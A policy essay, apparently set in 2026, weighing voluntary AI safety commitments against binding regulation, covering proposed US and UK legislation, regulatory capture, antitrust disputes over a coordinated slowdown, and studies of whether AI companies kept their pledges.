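Companies do not always calculate like this. Many managers obey rules because they think they should, and a regulator who treats them as cheats may make them less cooperative. Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, took account of both kinds of company in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*.

Ayres and Braithwaite advise a regulator to begin with persuasion. If a company refuses to change, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a fine, then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back towards persuasion. They draw these steps as a pyramid because they expect the regulator to settle most cases at the bottom.

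In their account, severe sanctions at the top make persuasion more effective. A manager who knows the company could eventually lose its licence for refusing has good reason to agree at the first meeting. Employees who already wanted to comply also have a stronger argument to give their colleagues. The middle steps are necessary too, because companies know that a regulator whose only sanction is closure will rarely use it over a minor violation.

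A voluntary code with no law behind it can help companies that already want to behave well by telling them what good practice is. When a company refuses to follow it, the people who run the code can only ask again or complain publicly.

The White House Accord looks like such a code on paper, since it has no penalties. But its signatories had watched the government freeze Anthropic's models with an export-control order that June. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). American companies therefore face a severe sanction, but the government has few options between a request and a freeze. Ayres and Braithwaite would want intermediate sanctions, and a company might too, if only to know what to expect.

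The two scholars also proposed *enforced self-regulation*, in which each company writes its own rules and a regulator approves them and punishes violations. This would suit AI reasonably well. The large laboratories already publish safety frameworks, so the regulator would not have to write rules from scratch. It would still have to know enough to reject a weak framework.

### What critics want a regulator to do

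Senator Bernie Sanders goes further than most supporters of regulation. He wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", and said technology leaders could not be trusted to honour their pledges (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). He and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

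A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for enforceable government standards and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition accepted that the companies' voluntary promises of transparency were a step forward, but objected that these extend only as far as the companies allow. It also asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws.

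In Britain, the demand for a regulator comes from inside Parliament. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, concluded that British law cannot protect people from harm AI is already causing. One reason, Rijo (2026) explains in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, is that people may never learn that AI influenced whether they got a job or were stopped by the police, so they cannot easily complain or claim compensation.

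Britain has regulators for equality, data protection and communications whose work involves AI, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which took evidence from them, noted that none focused exclusively on it. Computer Weekly reported that none can approve or refuse a new AI product. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI companies with drug companies and said that no developed country would consider doing without a medicines regulator.

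The committee recommended an AI Bill and an independent regulator able to take systems off the market. Under its plan, any system that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before a company could sell or use it. Everyone in the supply chain, from the developer to the final user, would have to look for risks and deal with them. Parliament would ban some uses of AI, including using software to infer people's emotions. The ban would also cover artificial general intelligence and superintelligence that risked widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control.

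OpenAI supported the general move towards stronger rules, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. Ministers were less eager. In July 2024 they had promised legislation on the most powerful models, but they had introduced no bill by the time the committee reported. The committee gave them two months to reply. At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

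### The bills in Congress

American proposals differ greatly in what the government could do with a bad test result. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Secure AI Development Act in July 2026. It would require the most advanced models to be tested in a secure environment before release and create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). But the government could not stop a release or make a company fix what the tests found, according to *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The director of the National Security Agency would only send guidance. Such a law would make officials more likely to discover a danger, but it would not penalize a company for ignoring one.

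Warner planned to ask the Senate on 24 September to pass a bill requiring safety tests before companies release new models (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). A Republican blocked it by objecting, and Warner vowed to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Three stronger proposals followed in November and December. Hashim and colleagues found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

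| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

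FRONTIER is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Its officials could stop a dangerous model, but companies would know less in advance about how dangerous a model must be before officials would stop it.

Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system, which largely solves the problem of detecting companies that skip their tests, because a company has to produce the results when it applies for a licence. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

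They judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would make accidents more expensive for the companies that cause them. It would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

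None of the three would override stronger state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an earlier Senate draft would have overridden them in exchange for a federal power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for companies.

The American proposals also cover a narrower set of harms than the British committee's. The July version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The November revision added risks from AI that improves itself. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants would not reach the July threshold, even though the British committee had this kind of system in mind.

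### Slow laws and small agencies

Legislation may arrive too late to affect the models that worry its supporters most. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the act was signed. If the president signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

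Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That improves the bills' prospects, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Trump could also veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

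Hashim and colleagues accept that Congress may be too slow and suggest that states could act first. In November a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state the authority to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. California would have unusual influence for a state because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there.

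Careful drafting can also save time later. The British committee wants Parliament to put broad principles in the law and leave the details to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. Voluntary testing can continue while legislators work. The slowness of law is a good argument for such interim measures, but abandoning legislation would delay binding rules even longer.

An agency also needs enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considered a federal framework under which models would have to pass an assessment before release. It concluded that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. But the institute pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that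 government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

A shortage of examiners would have opposite effects under different bills. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until somebody approves it, so a shortage would delay companies, which might then lobby for a larger agency or easier tests. If the government can only block models, a model goes on sale unless officials act, and the public bears the risk that they are too busy to do so.

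Governments can improve their staffing if they are willing to pay. Britain has built a strong technical team at AISI. Medicines regulators charge companies for reviewing their products, and an AI regulator could do the same.

### Companies that leave

An AI company that threatens to leave over a law would gain little by moving its head office. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to companies that sell AI models in the EU wherever their offices are, so a company can escape it only by giving up its EU customers. Meta did this on a small scale in July 2024, when it withheld a new Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Giving up American customers would cost most AI companies far more.

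Companies moving abroad is a more serious problem for rules that apply before a product is sold. The SAFE AI Act would require tests even of models that a company uses only internally, and would limit automated research inside the laboratory. A company could try to do that work abroad and return only when it had something to sell. It would need data centres, electricity and researchers willing to relocate, and the American government could use export controls to stop it from taking its best chips or models. Another country might still make a generous offer to attract it. Sanders's international rules would prevent this, but only if the governments competing for AI companies agreed to them.

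## The case that oversight will serve the largest companies or the government of the day

A regulator that can inspect companies, fine them and block releases helps the public only if it uses those powers in the public interest. Sceptics of both self-regulation and state regulation doubt that it would. Some economists and smaller AI companies expect the largest developers to shape any rules to suit themselves. Other critics worry more that the White House could use its power over AI companies to reward or punish them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia would rather keep the present rules than create a new body.

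### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or standards committee comes to serve the industry it oversees. The American economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in a 1971 paper, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. This can happen without bribery, because companies want things that only a government can provide, such as subsidies or barriers to new competitors, and politicians want votes and campaign money.

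The public usually loses this exchange because each person loses only a little. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new companies and costs each of 10 million customers €2 a year in higher prices. Four existing companies share the €20 million, or €5 million each. Few customers would spend an afternoon studying the rule to save €2, but each company would pay a lobbyist €500,000 to defend it, so politicians hear mostly from the companies.

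Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had allowed no new major airlines since its creation in 1938. But capture is not always permanent. Congress ended the board's control over routes and fares after 1978, although most large airlines opposed the change.

Washington's handling of AI fits Stigler's theory in part. Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by September 2026 the White House was considering two kinds of AI regulator, both to be run by industry. One resembled FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, and the other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's for films. Constantin also describes a pattern in which plans for binding review become voluntary after officials talk to the industry. Stigler would have expected this, though the order of events does not prove that lobbying caused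 each change. His theory also fits best when one organised industry faces a scattered public, whereas the AI industry is divided.

### The same cost for a large and a small developer

Regulation can favour large companies even when nobody has captured the regulator, because some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. Suppose two AI developers each keep 20% of their revenue as profit, and a new law then requires every developer to spend €5 million a year on tests, audits and record-keeping.

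| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €10 billion | €20 million |
| Profit before the law | €2 billion | €4 million |
| Compliance cost | €5 million | €5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 25% |
| Profit or loss after the law | €1.995 billion profit | €1 million loss |

The small developer pays 500 times as much relative to revenue. If it closes and the large developer wins half of its business, the large developer gains €10 million in revenue. If 60 cents of each extra euro is profit, that adds €6 million in profit, which more than covers the large developer's €5 million compliance cost. A large company's support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that the regulation would restrain it.

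In practice, costs are not entirely fixed, since a company with ten models has more to test than a company with one. But rules can also favour large companies by changing which suppliers customers choose. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became more concentrated. Most of this effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

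### Cohere and the developers of open models

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks the leading American laboratories want rules that would protect them from competitors. On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, Gomez responded in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He called the laboratories' request to relax competition law "a cartel by any other name". Gomez accepts that AI needs safety rules, but objects to a few companies both writing them and deciding how fast the technology advances.

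His main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC, the American financial regulator, needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital. It gave official status to three agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies for their ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies with that status, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

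The precedent is a good warning against granting official status without published criteria, but Gomez simplifies the history. The SEC admitted several more agencies in the 1980s and 1990s, and mergers then brought the number back to three. An AI standards body could avoid the first mistake by publishing its criteria for accrediting auditors. The conflict of interest would be harder to avoid if AI companies chose and paid their own auditors.

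Gomez also has a commercial interest in this argument. Cohere sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and seeks business from governments that do not want to depend on American suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that Cohere agreed in April 2026 to buy the German company Aleph Alpha, in a deal that would value the combined business at about $20 billion. Distrust of Cohere's American rivals helps its sales, and a standard written by those rivals could hurt them. His argument may still be right, but his interest is a reason to check it.

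Developers of open-weight models have a more technical concern. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. They cannot then monitor how other people use their copies or withdraw those copies if the model proves dangerous, as a company that keeps its weights private can. A standard that required monitoring after release would therefore be close to impossible for them to meet, though routine for Anthropic. 李 reported that some people in the industry fear the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would create such a barrier and leave open-model developers with little say in the standards.

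These developers have powerful allies. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open-weight AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). Three days later, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reported that Anthropic was the only one of the biggest AI companies that had not signed. But the developers' complaint does not settle whether publishing a very dangerous model is acceptable. If a model that helps people make biological weapons cannot be withdrawn once it is published, a rule against publishing it may be justified even though the rule favours companies with private models.

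### Why Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a new body

Huang, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each told President Trump that an industry-run oversight body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by 정 (2026) in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*. Their warning resembles Gomez's, although Meta and Nvidia are far larger than Cohere.

Accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted differ. CNN's Hadas Gold reported that he advised Trump against the plan. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), he did not ask Trump to abandon it when they spoke in August, but argued that the body's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach. If the second account is right, Zuckerberg was trying to influence who would oversee his company, which is an early step towards regulatory capture.

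In public Zuckerberg made a different argument, that market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Huang said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that hurt customers, because a bank can leave a supplier whose model leaks its data. It works much less well when a model breaks into someone else's computers, because the victim may not be a customer of the company responsible.

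Zuckerberg and Huang both have large sums at stake. Duprey (2026) points out in *Gang of 3* that they and Musk have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure. A slowdown could leave Meta with expensive data centres earning less than it planned. Nvidia's chips run most of the world's AI systems, so it earns more when many companies race to build larger models. Huang is also an informal adviser to Trump, as eNCA noted, and a formal regulator might reduce the influence this gives him.

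### A regulator that answers to the president

Mackenzie Austin fears political control more than corporate control. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) recounts how Trump warned AI companies not to slow development and spoke of using "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against them. He then hosted their leaders for the signing of the White House Accord. The next morning Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), revealed that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Days later Trump appointed Ferguson to the SI Force, the White House group that deals with the same companies.

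Austin thinks the accord's approval of regular meetings between the companies looks like informal permission under US antitrust law. But the administration could tolerate cooperation it liked and prosecute cooperation that slowed development. Companies would then have to consider what the president wants as well as what the law requires.

This is a serious problem for any regulator whose head the president can dismiss. But the threats, the FTC investigation and June's sudden export controls on Anthropic's models all came when the United States had no AI regulator, so not having one evidently does not prevent political interference. A law that set written criteria, required officials to give reasons and let companies appeal to a court would leave a president less room for favouritism than the existing arrangement does. Austin does not oppose oversight, but wants it to be representative, transparent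 and accountable.

### The antitrust suit against four AI companies

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind Grok. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. They allege that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money. The four named plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

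The plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement. The companies can reply that endorsing an idea in public is not a promise to act on it. If there was an agreement, the court must decide whether it unreasonably restrained trade. American courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which compares the harms and benefits to competition.

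In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety's sake could lose an antitrust case for the same reason.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work need not wait for an exemption. Yet Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. *Senators sought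 to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, although other senators had tried to add one to a defence bill.

The government caused some of the legal uncertainty. CEI, a free-market research group, noted in comments to the antitrust agencies that the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. For example, a laboratory that discovers a new way to attack AI models should be able to warn its rivals without fear of a lawsuit.

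In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One expert recalled that industries had often used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. Several suggested *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to sue over a plan they have described to it.

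Guidance would work well for shared tests, warnings about attacks and common reporting forms, because these need not limit what any company sells. It would help less with an agreement to slow down. A business review letter states what the Justice Department intends to do and does not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' suit. If a slowdown is necessary, a law requiring it of every company would be safer for the companies than a private agreement. One of the Chamber's experts preferred legal requirements, arguing that regulation before release was the best policy.

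### Exemptions for small developers and seats for outsiders

Supporters of oversight reply that a law can exempt small developers. In the worked example, a threshold of €500 million in revenue would save the small developer €5 million. A company just above the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, which it could probably afford. California's frontier AI law already applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

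An exemption largely solves the problem of fixed costs when its threshold depends on revenue. Hassabis's proposed threshold depends on a model's capabilities, so a start-up would lose its exemption just as its model became good enough to compete with the leaders. A government could reduce the burden by testing such models at public expense. Customers may be a harder problem, because if banks buy only from certified developers, an exempt developer has to pay for certification or lose the banks' business.

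Another reply is that people from outside the largest companies can sit on the bodies that write the rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposed adding government and civil society to the standards process that AI companies had offered the G7. An independent majority, as on Hassabis's proposed board, would make it harder for a few companies to write rules that disadvantage their competitors, especially if its members could see test results and publish their disagreements.

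But a seat does little for a group that cannot afford to fill it. If following a committee's work takes a full-time expert, at €150,000 a year, a large laboratory can send five people while a small charity may struggle to send one. Paying outsiders for their time would help, but it would not stop a president from choosing the independent members for their loyalty, so how members are appointed matters as much as the number of seats.

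Supporters also point out that large companies benefit when there are no rules, because they have lawyers, famous brands and access to officials. When the government froze Anthropic's models in June, the company could negotiate with the White House. A start-up short of cash might not have got a meeting or survived the wait. A public standard would also let an unknown company prove its product's safety to a customer who would otherwise buy from a famous one. This is a good answer to Zuckerberg and Huang, who prefer the present rules, but a weak one to Gomez, who wants rules and disputes only who should write them.

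### Where the evidence could decide

Supporters of self-regulation, supporters of binding law and the sceptics disagree partly about values, such as how much power to trust a government with. They also make different predictions, which can be tested against the record of existing codes, standards and watchdogs.

| Question | Supporters of self-regulation expect | Supporters of binding law expect | Sceptics expect |
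|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies keep promises that nobody enforces? | Usually, to protect their reputations | Not when a promise becomes expensive | Mainly when keeping them also hurts rivals |
| Who writes the standards? | The people who know the technology best | Industry, unless the state insists on a wider group | The largest companies, or people the government favours |
| Does adopting a standard change practice? | Yes, by spreading the best companies' methods | Yes, if inspectors check and can punish | It adds paperwork that large companies can afford |
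| What do watchdogs achieve? | Experts find faults and companies fix them | Little without legal powers | Results that suit whoever funds or appoints them |
| How do critics respond? | They drop complaints that companies have dealt with | They keep asking for a law | Some fall silent because speaking has become costly |

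## Whether AI companies keep promises that carry no penalty

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. No law required the companies to keep these promises, and the White House created no system for checking whether they did.

The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous faults, a practice called *red-teaming*, and to let outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward people who reported flaws. Other promises were to help the public recognise AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

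### What 16 companies disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the promises' wording. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately made all 480 scoring decisions and agreed on 363 (76%). All four researchers then discussed the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the promises were vague.

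The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

The scores varied even more between promises than between companies:

| What the companies promised | Companies that showed they had done it, out of 16 |
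|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies kept two promises, both of them easy. One was to describe what their models can do, which also advertises the models. The other was the promise about a forum, which they met by joining a consortium run by the US government's AI testing institute. Sharing information with the government was harder. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on it, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. This fits the prediction that companies keep easy promises and neglect hard ones, though the researchers did not measure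 how hard each promise was to keep.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google each met one, and the other eleven met none.

A company has a good reason to keep quiet about its security, since a detailed description could help a thief. The low scores for rewarding people who report flaws are better evidence of broken promises than that silence. A reward attracts reports only if people know about it, so a company that advertises none probably offers none. The average score was 34%, and half of the companies scored zero. Salesforce had a reward programme but did not specify that it covered AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point.

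### Why a high score may mean little

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could score zero because it guards its weights well but says nothing about it, or earn the points by publishing an excellent security policy that it ignores. The researchers deliberately left out leaks and news reports, so they could not detect when a company ignored its published policy. They acknowledge that only one of the eight promises was to publish anything.

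The scoring was also generous when a company's conduct was mixed. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but several of them made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%.

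The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that scored 60% might have scored 55% without signing, or it might have scored 20%. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no similar companies that had not signed to compare it with.

Some of the researchers' results suggest that the promises may have had little effect on what companies do. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged less than 45%. The extra two months probably don't explain such a large gap, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, had the six highest scores. Sceptics could cite this as evidence that voluntary codes suit the largest companies, though large companies also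 employ more people to write safety documents.

The researchers recommend that future promises specify what counts as keeping them. They also recommend that companies later publish a report, for example after six months, on what they did and which of those actions they would not have taken without the promise. Anthropic already had a web page that matched each of its promises with its actions. Outsiders still need to check such pages, because companies can judge themselves too generously. Meta, for instance, counted its public documents about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers did not accept this.

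### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made more precise promises. Each said it would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all.

Anyone online can check whether a company has published a framework, and writing one costs very little compared with training a model. Yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed the promise to publish one had not done so by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. So companies can break even a cheap, easily checked promise when doing so carries no penalty.

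The other twelve companies did publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these on 65 criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. The criteria drew on older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the companies scored poorly. The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

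A company that promises "appropriate safeguards" before release can hardly break its promise, because it decides what is appropriate. A breach is clearer when the promise sets a measurable threshold. For example, if a company promised to delay release until outside testers failed in at least 95 of 100 attempts to get weapons advice from the model, it would break its promise by launching after they failed in only 80.

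### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the most definite promises in the industry. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out a series of safety levels. A model that crossed a capability threshold, for example by being able to help someone make biological weapons, needed the next level's safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

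Anthropic says the policy changed its products. To meet the policy's third level, it built filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it turned on that level's safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own work, but the filters are a product change, and most voluntary promises can't be shown to have led to one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

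Then, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
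- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and growth first, so there was little prospect that they would soon require rivals to take the same precautions.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Some of the highest levels might be impossible to meet alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

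Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

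That reasoning led Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, to cut corners. The difficulty of testing is a separate problem that regulation alone would not solve. A regulator that ordered a pause at a certain level of danger would also need a test that could detect that level.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes two lists, one of what it will do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on its models' risks. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require a review.

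In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that AI companies' safety promises were worthless. Others expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, as long as it did not interfere much with business.

Anthropic can reply that it never trained a model in defiance of the rule. It announced and explained the change, and made it before reaching the levels it thought it could not meet. But people outside the company had relied on the promise for exactly those levels. A promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it as soon as it expects the promise to become too burdensome. OpenAI also left itself an exception. In April 2025 it wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without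 comparable safeguards.

Less than two months after the withdrawal, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public and gave up sales, though its policy no longer included the threat of a pause. The withdrawal therefore does not show that Anthropic became careless. Companies can act cautiously without promising to, and they can also abandon their promises, so outsiders cannot know in advance what a company will do. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

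### The EU code: voluntary to sign, with a law behind it

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must still obey the AI Act. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all makers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few companies with the most advanced models.

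Its drafters avoided some of the vagueness of the White House promises. In 2023 companies undertook to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had. The European code is much more specific about who in a company must deal with risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company has to assign four responsibilities:

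1. overseeing how the company handles serious risks
2. owning those risks, that is, managing them
3. supporting and monitoring the people who manage them
4. providing assurance that the arrangements work

Under the code, a company must describe in its safety framework how it assigns responsibilities, and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. An inspector could ask for the name and budget attached to each of the four assignments. The code still leaves room for argument, as shown by the legal analysis and checklist the Commission published to explain it.

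About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Kroet (2025) reported. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also noted that the first list had no Chinese companies.

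Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Yet Meta signed the White House promises in 2023 and the White House Accord in 2026, neither of which carried a penalty. One refusal is weak evidence, and Kaplan's objection may be sincere, but companies have more reason to read a code closely when a regulator will use it.

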